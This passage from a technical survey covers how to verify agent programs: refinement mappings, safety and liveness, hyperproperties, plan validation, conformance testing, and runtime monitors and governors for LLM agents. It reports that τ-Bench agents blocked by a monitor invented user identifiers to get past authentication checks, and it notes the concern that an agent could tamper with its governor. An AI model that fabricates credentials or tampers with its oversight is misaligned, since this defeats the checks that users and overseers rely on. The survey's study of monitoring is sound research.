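The added variables are part of the proof and need not exist in the running program. Suppose a verifier writes a specification of A* on the five-town map, with a hidden open list and a visible answer. The stored table implements this specification because it returns the same route. To construct the mapping, the verifier can add a variable that steps through the open lists of the A* run before the table returns S-B-G. The proof would be correct even though the table has no open list. A refinement proof therefore shows that the program's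 visible behaviour is consistent with the specification's hidden state, but the program may contain nothing like that state.

### A two-state model of A*

One model of A* has only two states, "searching" and "answered". From "searching", the model can continue searching or return a route and move to "answered", where it stays. The refinement mapping sends a configuration to "searching" if A* has not yet returned a route, and to "answered" otherwise.

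In the run on the five-town map, the start and the first three steps all map to "searching". The fourth step, in which A* takes G off the open list and returns S-B-G, leads to "answered". Each expansion becomes a step from "searching" to itself.

A property that holds for all traces of this model also holds for the agent. For example, the model never returns a second route, so A* doesn't either. The model is useful because we can prove this without examining the open list.

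The mapping cannot be reversed. The open list contains A, B and D after step 1, and B, G and D after step 2. Both configurations map to "searching", so knowing only that the model is searching isn't enough to tell which list the agent has. Also knowing the number of steps taken wouldn't be enough, because A* and uniform-cost search can have different lists after the same number of steps.

The model also allows a run that searches forever, so "the agent eventually answers" is false of the model. It is true of A* on any finite map with positive road costs and a route to the goal, because a town can return to the open list only when the program finds a strictly lower-cost route to it, and a finite map has finitely many routes without loops. A verifier would have to prove separately that the agent eventually answers and add this to the model as an assumption.

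The model also doesn't show whether the answer is right. The faulty version of A* that stops as soon as it puts G on the open list moves from "searching" to "answered" too, but it returns the wrong path, S-A-G.

### Adding the open list to the model

Suppose the verifier adds the open list to the model but records only the names of the open towns. With five towns, there are at most 2^5 = 32 possible sets of names, which is easy to manage. But the set {A, B, D} doesn't determine which town A* expands next, so the model must allow all three. It therefore also describes many other search algorithms. The verifier could still use it to prove that the program never expands a town before finding it.

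A verifier might instead give A, B and D fixed probabilities of coming next. This produces a Markov chain in which the next step depends only on the set of names on the list. In A*, the next step also depends on the values of f, so two searches with the same names on their lists can expand different towns.

If the model includes the values of f, it can determine which town comes off the list, except when there are ties. To determine what goes onto the list, it also needs the roads and the costs of the best routes found so far, including those to closed towns. To return the route, it needs the pointers. With these additions, the model contains nearly everything that A* stores and is no longer much simpler than the program.

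A model can still abstract away some detail. In the version of A* that keeps duplicates, the open list after step 3 contains G at 6, D at 9 and the abandoned entry for G at 7. A refinement mapping can delete the abandoned entry, which gives the same list as the version that overwrites old entries. This loses nothing a verifier needs to check which towns remain open, but it does lose information about memory use.

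### When the memory has no limit

A model with an open list also needs memory to store it, and how large that memory can grow affects whether a computer can check the model automatically. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) studies this question for behavior trees, a common kind of robot controller.

A *behaviour tree* is a controller that game developers first used for computer-controlled characters. Its leaves check conditions or carry out actions, and the nodes above them decide which leaves to run. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a selector node tries them in order until one succeeds. A signal called a tick starts each pass through the tree. A *stateful* behaviour tree also has a blackboard, a memory that lasts from one tick to the next.

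One of their examples is a tree with five nodes and a whole number x on its blackboard. At each tick, the tree halves x if x is even and otherwise replaces it with 3x + 1. If x starts at 6, it becomes 3 after the first tick and 10 after the second.

If the blackboard and the inputs have only finitely many possible values, the tree is equivalent to a finite automaton. Serbinowska and colleagues prove this by treating each combination of active node, node statuses and blackboard contents as one state. If x could take 1,000 values, the five nodes, each with one of four statuses, would give at most 5 × 4^5 × 1,000 = 5,120,000 states. A model checker, a program that explores such states systematically, can then test properties of the tree. Their tool, BehaVerify, translates trees for an existing model checker, which verified a tree with 20,000 nodes in about 32 seconds.

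Stateful behaviour trees can compute anything a Turing machine can if the blackboard can hold whole numbers of any size. The proof encodes the machine's tape as the digits of one number, the position of its reading head as another number, and each of its rules as a small subtree. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop, so no tool can decide, for every tree with unbounded numbers, whether the tree will ever reach a given state. Tools can still answer this question for many individual trees, and people can prove results about others.

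The five-node tree shows how hard one case can be. The claim that x eventually reaches 1 from every positive starting value is the Collatz conjecture, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. Limiting x makes automatic checking possible but changes the program. Starting from 27, x climbs to 9,232 before it falls to 1, so a model that capped x at 999 would not reproduce that run.

The same applies to an open list. On one fixed map with whole-number costs, the overwriting version of A* has finitely many possible lists, though there may be too many to explore. Across all maps, the number of towns and the size of their costs have no limit. A verifier can still use the proof by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, which covers every map without listing the possible states.

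The size of a step in the model also affects which properties are true. BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, while another tool, MoVe4BT, steps through the nodes within a tick. In one experiment, a number rises to a target value and stays there, and a node checks whether it has reached the target. The claim "eventually the check always succeeds" is true in BehaVerify's model but false in MoVe4BT's, where the check isn't active at every step. Serbinowska and colleagues therefore had to compare the tools on the weaker claim that the check succeeds at least once.

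### Refining an agent with beliefs and plans

Some agent programs store their beliefs and plans explicitly, which might make it easier to connect a model with the computation. Aştefănoaei and de Boer check refinement between two languages for such agents. An agent in the abstract language, BUnity, has beliefs and a set of actions, and may perform any action whose conditions are met, in any order. An agent in the more concrete language, BUpL, also has plans that order its actions and repair rules that replace a plan when an action fails.

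In their example, blocks A and B are on the floor and C is on top of A. The agent has to build a tower with A at the bottom, B in the middle and C on top. The BUnity agent may move any free block until the tower is complete, so it could waste time moving C onto B and back again. The BUpL agent plans to move B onto A and then C onto B. Its first move fails because C is in the way. A repair rule moves C to the floor, and the agent starts the plan again.

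To check refinement, the method runs the two agents together. Whenever the BUpL agent takes a visible action, the BUnity agent must take the same one. The check fails if they can reach a state where the BUnity agent cannot do this. The test is exact because a BUnity agent's beliefs after a given action are always the same, which makes the abstract model deterministic.

In a longer version, the agents can also clean the floor, and nothing stops them from cleaning forever. The model checker therefore returns endless cleaning as a counterexample to the property that the BUnity agent eventually builds the tower. The property holds under a fairness assumption, which here means that an agent cannot forever ignore an action that remains available. With fairness assumed for both agents, the checker confirmed the refinement in 0.67 seconds of processor time.

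A safety property of the BUnity agent, such as never moving a block that has another on top, then holds for the BUpL agent too. But the BUnity agent has no plans, and using or replacing a plan is a silent step. Another BUpL agent with different plans and repair rules would pass the same check as long as all its moves were permitted.

Without a storage limit, an agent whose beliefs can contain even one function symbol, such as "the successor of", can count upwards forever and have infinitely many states. The model checker may then never finish searching them, although it might still find a violation.

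### What it takes to have an architecture

Programmers often describe an agent by its architecture, for instance by saying that it has beliefs and goals or that it plans. In *What Does It Mean to Have an Architecture?* (in *From Animals to Robots and Back*, ed. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, 2014), Logan tries to make such claims precise enough to check.

For Logan, an architecture provides a language for describing an agent's states and steps, and constrains which are possible. Its formal model is the set of all transition systems that satisfy the constraints. A property belongs to the architecture if it holds in all of them. One of his examples is SimpleAPL, a small programming language for which *A Logic of Agent Programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2007) had presented a logic. In the SimpleAPL architecture, an agent gives up a goal only when it believes it has achieved it.

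On this account, a program has an architecture if its transition system can be mapped to one of the systems in the set. The mapping must take initial states to initial states, and sequences of low-level steps to the corresponding basic actions. For example, if a program has variables x and y, we might translate x = 1 as "the agent believes p" and y = 1 as "the agent has the goal q".

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines the architecture as a fixed interpreter that runs the agent's program one time step at a time. Logan's later account treats an architecture as a description that fits the program, so one program can have several. A*, for example, would have both the two-state architecture and a more detailed one with an open list.

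*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) describes an agent's architecture by its modules and connections, the properties and certificates it maintains, and the models or tools that supply its capabilities. Translating the agent into another architecture can preserve this structure without preserving the evidence for a property, so the paper's compiler has to carry over the theorem, parameters and evidence behind each certificate, and it reruns the verifier.

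The main difficulty with Logan's definition is that it doesn't limit how contrived the mapping can be. Suppose the stored table uses four processor instructions to read the request, find the row, copy the route and return it. The program then has five configurations, counting the one before the first instruction. The A* run also has five, from the start to step 4. We can pair them in order, so that each instruction corresponds to a step of A* and the last one returns S-B-G. Read literally, the definition implies that the table has the architecture of A* on this map.

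The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued more generally in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs, if the mapping is permissive enough. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, to implement an automaton, a system must also make the right transitions from states it does not happen to enter. This requirement rules out the contrived mapping for the table. If the road from B to G cost 8 instead of 3, A* would return S-A-G, but the table would still go through the same four instructions and return S-B-G.

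A larger table with a row for every map in some collection would give the right answer here. We could then define a mapping that does the search itself, by reading the map from the table's memory, running A* on it and assigning the resulting open lists to the table's configurations. To exclude such cases, a verifier has to either limit what the mapping may calculate, or change part of the agent's stored state and check whether its later steps change as the model predicts. Causal abstraction takes the second approach.

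## What can be certified from behaviour alone

Many of the properties required of an agent concern only its inputs and actions. Two agents with the same behaviour either both have such a property or both lack it, so a verifier can study it without knowing how the program computes its actions. But a verifier normally sees a limited number of finite traces, while the property covers everything the agent might do. How much the verifier can conclude from those traces depends on the kind of property.

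### Safety and liveness

What a finite trace can settle depends first on the distinction between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction precise. It represents an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set. The states can include a program's memory, but the definitions also work for sequences of visible inputs and actions.

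P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. "The agent never drives along a closed road" is an example, because nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A monitor, a program that checks a trace as it grows, can therefore detect a violation when it happens. A trace without a violation doesn't show that the agent satisfies P, since the next action might violate it.

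Some violations are harder to recognise. "The agent never returns a route that costs more than necessary" is also a safety property, because the mistake is final once the agent returns the route. But to detect the mistake, a monitor must work out that a cheaper route exists, which may take as much computation as the original search.

P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies P. "The agent eventually answers every request" is an example. An agent that has been silent for an hour might still answer in the next minute, so no finite trace can refute the property. No finite trace can confirm it either, because an agent that has answered a thousand requests might ignore the next one. A finite trace can confirm a few liveness properties, such as "the agent answers at least once". A single answer confirms this one, though only for the run in which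 it occurs.

Engineers often avoid the difficulty by setting a deadline. "The agent answers every request within ten seconds" is a safety property, because ten seconds of silence is enough to violate it. The deadline also makes the requirement stricter, since an agent that sometimes takes eleven seconds would fail it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part excludes every execution whose beginning already rules out P. The liveness part excludes exactly the remaining executions that violate P, if any. For a route-finder, "the agent returns a cheapest route" splits into never returning a more expensive route (safety) and eventually returning a route (liveness).

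To prove the safety part, a verifier usually looks for an invariant that excludes the bad event, and to prove the liveness part, a variant like the one in the grid example. Both kinds of proof cover all runs, but they normally require access to the program.

### Properties that compare several runs

Suppose a route-finding agent stores its user's home address and also plans routes for other people. The user wants the address to have no effect on the routes they see. No single trace can violate this requirement. If the agent shows someone the route S-B-G, we still need to know what it would have shown with a different address.

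Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. A property of single traces is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which complete behaviours are acceptable, so it still concerns behaviour alone. One of their main examples is noninterference, a security policy that Goguen and Meseguer introduced, which requires that removing high-clearance users' commands does not change what low-clearance users observe.

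If the agent is deterministic, two traces with the same public inputs but different addresses and routes can refute the user's requirement. To confirm it, a verifier would have to compare every pair of traces with the same public inputs and different addresses. If the agent makes random choices, different routes may be harmless. One policy for such systems requires that, for any two traces, there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. A finite sample of runs cannot show that an agent violates this policy, because the missing trace might be possible but not yet recorded.

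Some performance requirements are also hyperproperties. Suppose an agent answers in 0.2 seconds in 99 runs and in 30 seconds in one. The average over all 100 runs is about 0.5 seconds, so the agent meets the requirement that the average response time over all runs is below one second, although someone who looked only at the slow run would conclude that it fails.

Verifying a hyperproperty on a behaviour model also doesn't guarantee that the program has it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on each run. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about the bit. Suppose this system is the model of a program that always outputs the secret. Every trace of the program is a trace of the model, so trace inclusion holds and safety properties carry over, but the program leaks the secret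 on every run.

Some hyperproperties avoid this problem. For example, if the public inputs determine the model's public outputs, any program whose traces all belong to the model has the same property, because removing traces cannot create a difference between those that remain. A verifier who wants to prove secrecy on a model must therefore choose a policy that refinement preserves.

The usual logics for specifying behaviour cannot express many of these requirements because each formula refers to one execution at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced logics whose formulas can refer to several executions at once.

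### Checking a finished plan

Checking whether a given plan works is much easier. The program VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) needs only the plan and a description of the task in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard language in planning research. The description gives the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action.

For a simple plan, VAL starts in the initial state and goes through the actions in order. It checks that each action's preconditions hold, then removes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true and updates any numbers. The plan is valid if every action can be executed and the final state meets the goal.

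On the five-town map, "drive from X to Y" would require the vehicle to be in X and a road to lead from X to Y. VAL would accept the plan S-B-G, because the vehicle is in S at the start, in B after one action and in G after two. It would reject a plan that began with "drive from B to G", because the vehicle starts in S. If the goal is only to reach G, S-A-G is also valid. Proving that a plan is optimal requires a different kind of certificate.

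Plans that involve continuous change are harder to check. Suppose a battery's charge must stay above a minimum during a three-hour action, and the margin after t hours is t⁴ − 3t + 1. The margin is 1 at the start and 73 at the end. A validator that checked only these two moments would accept the plan, but the margin is −1 after one hour. VAL must therefore check whether the margin reaches zero at any time in between. Howey and colleagues restrict the equations that a task may contain, because no method finds every such time for every possible expression.

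The plan validator VAL checks a plan in the same way whether A*, a stored table or a person produced it. The organisers of the third International Planning Competition used VAL to check several thousand plans from the competing programs. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that this became possible once the competition had defined precisely what its planning language meant. VAL has also checked plans written by people for a space operations project, and it can suggest repairs to a faulty plan.

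A valid plan doesn't show that the planner is reliable, since its next plan might be faulty. But a user who runs VAL on every plan before carrying it out can rely on those that pass, even without verifying the planner.

The result depends on the task description. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, note that a verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". If workers have closed the road from B to G and nobody has updated the description, VAL will accept a plan that fails.

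The requirements can be wrong as well. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. A proof that the robot meets the requirement would then be correct but useless. They add that nobody can formally prove that a specification is desirable, because we have no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

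### How many tests would be enough?

Sometimes a verifier wants to go beyond checking each output and know that a device will match its specification for every possible sequence of inputs. *Conformance testing* tries to establish this for a black box, a device that the tester can operate but not open. The specification is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a fixed output and next state for each combination of state and input.

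Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can show that a device matches its specification. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a device could match the specification for the first N inputs, differ from then on, and still pass every test. The tester therefore has to assume something about the device, usually a limit on its number of internal states.

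The W-method tests whether a device matches a specification by observing only the device's inputs and outputs. Edward Moore studied such experiments in 1956, and M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978) independently found this systematic way to construct the tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The tester needs input sequences that lead to each state of the specification, and others whose outputs tell its states apart. Each test is a sequence that leads to a state, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs and then a sequence that tells states apart. If the device has at most k more states than the specification and passes all the tests, it matches the specification on every input sequence.

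One example is a machine that reads strings of the letters a and b and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is a. It has four states, reached by the empty string, a, aa and ab. The empty string and a are enough to tell the states apart. With k = 0, the method produces 14 different strings, none longer than four letters. If a device has at most four states and handles these 14 strings correctly, it handles all of the infinitely many possible strings correctly.

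This is a strong guarantee from so few tests, but it requires many more if the device may have extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as growing in proportion to n² × pᵏ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification, p the number of possible inputs and k the number of extra states.

A door with a keypad of ten digits is supposed to stay locked whatever anyone types, so its specification has one state. The actual door opens if someone types 7-2-9-4. It needs only four states, three more than the specification, to record whether the user has typed zero, one, two or three correct digits. A wrong digit takes it back to zero.

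With n = 1, p = 10 and k = 3, the formula gives 10⁴ = 10,000 tests, which are all the four-digit sequences. If the tester resets the device before each one, only one of them exposes the fault. A tester who tried 1,000 different sequences would have a 10% chance of finding it. A cleverer selection wouldn't help, because for every four-digit sequence there is a four-state device that opens only for that sequence. The tester cannot rule out that device unless the sequence occurs in the tests.

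Each extra digit in the code adds one state to the device and multiplies the number of tests by ten. A 20-digit code needs only 20 states, but trying every possible code at a million tests per second would take about three million years.

Vaandrager and Melse note that a tester usually cannot justify a small upper bound on the number of states in a black box, because each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double that number. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) also reports that the bound is hard to estimate in practice.

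Vaandrager and Melse therefore propose replacing the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the device lies within k inputs of a point that the tester knows how to reach. They prove that tests from the W-method and several related methods are also sufficient under this assumption.

For the keypad with k = 3, this covers devices with up to 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 states, instead of four. The same 10,000 tests are enough, because they reach every state within three key presses and then try every key. A device with a five-digit code would still pass them all. The new assumption is still about the device's internal structure, and tests alone cannot confirm it.

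Internal state therefore matters even when the claim is only about behaviour. If a route-finder clears its lists after each answer, what happened before a request doesn't affect the answer, so a tester can try each possible request once, provided there are finitely many. But a route-finder that keeps its open list for the next request could have a huge number of states between requests. A tester who sees only the answers doesn't know which of these programs is running.

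### Why no procedure can verify every agent

A verifier who can read the program can do more than run tests. But Jilk (2016) argues in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that no single procedure can verify every agent, even with access to the code.

In Jilk's model, an agent alternates between acting and receiving an input, and its policy chooses each action based on the history so far. A set of rules divides all possible histories into good and bad ones. Some histories must be bad, and the agent must always have an acceptable action available as long as its history is good. Jilk proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and every such set of rules, whether the agent always follows the rules. He uses Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property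 or none do.

For any program M, we can build an agent that runs M for n steps in its nth cycle, then takes a permitted action if M is still running and a forbidden one if M has stopped. The agent behaves well forever if and only if M never stops. A procedure that could verify every agent could therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Jilk's proof has a small gap. His condition allows rules under which the right action depends on later input, such as a rule that the agent must predict every coin toss. No agent could be sure of keeping such a rule, so a procedure that always returns "no" would be correct for these rules. The result does hold for rules that a program can check, provided the agent always has an action that is acceptable whatever input follows.

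The theorem concerns a procedure for all agents, so people can still prove properties of particular ones. Jilk gives the trivial case of an agent that never acts. A more useful case is seL4, an operating-system kernel that engineers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Russell and colleagues cite it as a complete, general-purpose kernel with a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The theorem also does not apply to agents with a fixed, finite memory, because a model checker can in principle explore all their states.

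Another way round the theorem is to control the agent while it runs. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that receives the history and the agent's next proposed action. It lets the action through if the rules allow it and otherwise substitutes a permitted one. Developers would have to verify only the governor, and the proof would remain valid when they changed the agent or it learned something new.

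Jilk thinks this would be much less work than proving every new version of the agent correct, but he sees problems. The rules would have to forbid tampering with the governor. If the agent can write programs that act as its successors, the governor would have to judge those programs, and the original problem returns. Requiring every successor to use the same governor might help, but it would restrict what the successors could be.

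Jilk's main objection is that the governor checks actions, but people care about their consequences, and predicting those requires a reliable model of the physical world and the people in it. He concludes that researchers should stop speaking of certainty about general AI, though he accepts that the same methods may be useful for narrow systems in restricted settings. His objection does not rule out a guarantee about actions alone, such as "the agent never sends a payment without approval", if the governor can see every payment and every approval.

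### Evidence from agents built on language models

Developers now apply plan checking and runtime enforcement to agents that use a large language model to choose their actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. A monitor that checks an action before the agent carries it out cannot check actions that the agent has not yet generated.

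Suppose, for example, that a vehicle on the five-town map starts at S with 6 units of fuel, each road uses as much fuel as its cost, and a monitor blocks any road that needs more fuel than the vehicle has left. The monitor allows the agent to drive from S to A, which uses 2 units. The vehicle now has 4 units, but the road from A to G needs 5, so the monitor blocks it. The agent has obeyed the rule but can't reach G by this route. Checking the whole plan in advance would have rejected S-A-G, which needs 7 units, and accepted S-B-G, which needs exactly 6.

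Dantas and colleagues report a similar gap on τ-Bench, a benchmark of agents carrying out transactions under written policies. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, so stronger models might do better.

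A system can block an agent's forbidden actions without making the agent less useful. Agent-C, another system in the review, rejects forbidden actions and steers the model towards permitted ones. With GPT-5, it raised rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task utility from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Checking complete plans before execution avoids the problem of short horizons, but only if the whole plan exists in advance. The tool AgentProof treats agent workflows as fixed graphs and can check one with 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Most deployed agents choose their actions as they go, so they have no such graph to check. According to the review, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions.

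The descriptions that verifiers rely on are also often wrong. On Planetarium, a benchmark for translating ordinary language into PDDL, GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid task descriptions 96.1% of the time but described the intended task only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. If a translation added a nonexistent road from S to G, a validator such as VAL would accept a plan to drive along it. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a validator cannot detect this kind of mistake by checking the plan.

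Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medical research, to rate the evidence for nine main claims. Seven, including the translation figures and the τ-Bench result, received the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two received "Moderate": that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models write syntactically correct formulas in temporal logic more than 90% of the time. The reviewers started every claim at "High", but GRADE's rules start observational studies at "Low", so a stricter reading would lower the ratings further.

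One person selected the review's 38 studies. When three of the review's authors later screened the results of a repeated search, they agreed on ten eligible papers that predated the original search but were not among the 38. The figures are therefore better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

ProbGuard, one system in the review, is designed to give earlier warnings. It learns a Markov chain from an agent's past traces and estimates how likely a violation is to follow. In autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. Its forecasts start from a simplified state that omits much of what the agent stores, so they can be wrong if the omitted information affects what the agent does next.

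## When internal state changes later behaviour

A behaviour model can leave out part of an agent's internal state without loss if that part never affects what the agent does. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that gives the exact condition for this in simple machines that read a string of letters and accept or reject it.

### The Myhill-Nerode criterion

Suppose such a machine has read either the string x or the string y, and more letters may follow. If there is a continuation z for which exactly one of xz and yz is acceptable, the machine must be in different states after x and y, because reading z from the same state would give the same result. If there is no such continuation, one state is enough for both strings. Strings that can share a state form a class, and the smallest correct machine has exactly one state per class. If there are infinitely many classes, no machine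 with finitely many states can be correct.

The machine from the previous section accepts strings of a's and b's whose second-to-last letter is a. It has to distinguish aa from ab, because adding an a to each gives aaa, which it should accept, and aba, which it should reject. It doesn't need to distinguish b from the empty string, since no continuation makes one acceptable and the other not. Comparing all strings this way gives four classes. A program that stored every letter would have infinitely many internal states, but its answers would depend only on which of the four classes the string belonged to.

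For agents, actions take the place of acceptance. A behaviour model must distinguish two internal states exactly when some future sequence of inputs would make the agent act differently depending on which state it started in. If the agent makes random choices, acting differently means taking actions with different probabilities.

Which distinctions between internal states matter therefore depends on the possible inputs. On the fixed five-town map, the only input is the request "S to G", so someone who observes only the answer never sees any effect of what A* has on its lists. They could see an effect if roads can close or a user can interrupt the search.

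### Closed roads and interrupted searches

If the road from B to G closes before the agent receives its request, A* returns S-A-G, which now has the lowest cost, 7. The stored table still returns S-B-G, and the driver gets stuck at B.

A* and uniform-cost search give different answers after another change to the map. Suppose B-G closes and a new bypass cuts the cost of D-G from 4 to 1, while A* keeps its old estimates. The cheapest route is now S-D-G, with a cost of 6, and uniform-cost search finds it. A* returns S-A-G, with a cost of 7, because its stored h(D) of 4 is now too high and gives D an f of 9. The estimates did not affect the answer on the original map, but a behaviour model that covers both maps has to include them.

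Suppose the agent also accepts a "stop" input, which makes it return the best complete route it has found so far. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before it tries another. If a depth-first agent tries D first, then B, then A, and keeps the cheapest route, it returns S-B-G when uninterrupted, as A* does. If the user stops both after two expansions, A* has expanded S and A and returns S-A-G at 7, while the depth-first agent has expanded S and D and returns S-D-G at 9. After one expansion neither has a complete route, and after three both have S-B-G, so a tester would see a difference only by stopping them after exactly two.

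The two-state model of A*, with "searching" and "answered", can't predict these results because it uses one state for moments at which stopping the search would give different answers. The model is easy to fix for this map. A counter of expansions from zero to three, with the respective answers none, none, S-A-G and S-B-G, reproduces every interrupted run, though it still contains no open list.

The contents of the open list can affect the result when the map changes during a search. Suppose the user pauses A* after its third expansion, the road B-G closes, and the program removes every open entry that uses this road before continuing. The version of A* that overwrites old entries has already replaced G through A with G through B, so removing that entry leaves only D, and the program returns S-D-G at 9. The version that keeps duplicates still has G through A at 7 and returns S-A-G. A program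 that discarded its lists and restarted would also return S-A-G.

A refinement mapping can safely delete the abandoned entry for G while the road map stays fixed, but here that entry determines which route the driver gets.

### Learning a Markov chain from traces

Few agents are small enough for a verifier to work through their possible inputs like this, and tests alone cannot establish an upper limit on the number of states in a black box. A verifier can instead learn a behaviour model from recorded runs, as the early-warning system ProbGuard does (Wang, Wei, Poskitt and Sun, 2025, revised 2026).

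Their method starts with *predicates*, true-or-false statements about the agent and its surroundings that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the predicates are that the stove is on, that the robot is in the kitchen, and that the robot has been away for at least ten minutes. The modelled state records only which predicates are true, so any two moments with the same true predicates count as the same state, whatever else has happened.

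The program then counts how often each state follows each other state in the recorded traces. In one example, the chain gives the step from "stove off, robot in kitchen" to "stove on, robot in kitchen" a probability of 31/184, or about 0.17. The program adds one to the count of every step that the domain's rules allow, so that it doesn't treat a rare step as impossible. If a state has ten recorded departures and three possible successors, a successor that never followed it in the traces gets a probability of 1/13 instead of 0.

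While the agent runs, a monitor looks up the agent's current state and uses the chain to calculate the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. The monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. It can end the task, or add a warning to the language model's prompt and let the model choose again.

Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. The car's chance of breaking the rule depends on whether the light has been yellow for one second or nine, but the predicates alone do not show which. In Myhill and Nerode's terms, the two moments have different futures, so the model has to separate them. Wang and Wei do this by adding a countdown to the chain for these rules.

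They tested the monitor on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, it gave a warning before every violation. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs. The longest warning was the 15.84 seconds that Dantas and colleagues quote in their review, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one of those a hundredth of a second before. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds and the shortest to 0.77, but the false-alarm rate was 100%. Even at θ = 0.5, it was 75%. In the harder scenarios, the monitor gave a useful warning time only at settings that also flagged most or all safe runs.

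The second domain was a set of simulated household tasks, which an agent built on GPT-4o-mini carried out with these results:

| Monitor | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Ends the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Ends the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Ends the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Ends the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
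| Warns the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs then ended with neither a completed task nor a violation. Warning the model gave a better trade-off than ending the task at the same threshold. Warning cut unsafe runs by about 27 percentage points and completed tasks by 12, while ending the task cut unsafe runs by 38 points and completed tasks by 49.

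### How many traces the guarantee needs

Wang and Wei also give a statistical guarantee for the learned chain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted chance of staying safe is within ε of the true one. The strongest version requires enough recorded departures nᵢ from every state i:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − ⅔ε)²]

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of departures from i to j, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. B measures how much small single-step errors can grow into errors about the long run.

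For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household chains needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving chains had a B of 10⁷ to 10⁸, because the car stays in the same modelled state from one step to the next more than 99.9% of the time. B is squared in the formula, so no realistic amount of data would be enough. For driving, Wang and Wei therefore stopped adding one to the counts and accepted a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property. This method needed between 185 and 1,016 traces.

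The experiments used 30 traces for each driving scenario and each household task, fewer than any of these bounds require. The smallest requirement, 185, matches the textbook formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which gives 184.4. With 30 traces, the same formula gives an error ε of up to about 0.25, so a predicted safety of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value of 0.65. Wang and Wei say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify the learned chains, and the results support the claim that it is useful.

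More traces would bring the estimates within the bounds, but they would not fix an inadequate abstraction, whose predicates leave out something that affects the agent's future. Wang and Wei also acknowledge this problem, which the guarantee does not cover because it applies to errors from limited sampling.

### A hidden mode

An invented example shows how wrong the risk estimates can then be, even with unlimited data. At the start of each episode, an agent enters one of two internal modes that no predicate records. In 10% of episodes, it enters the faulty mode and fails on its first visit to a workshop. In the other 90%, it makes ten safe visits and stops.

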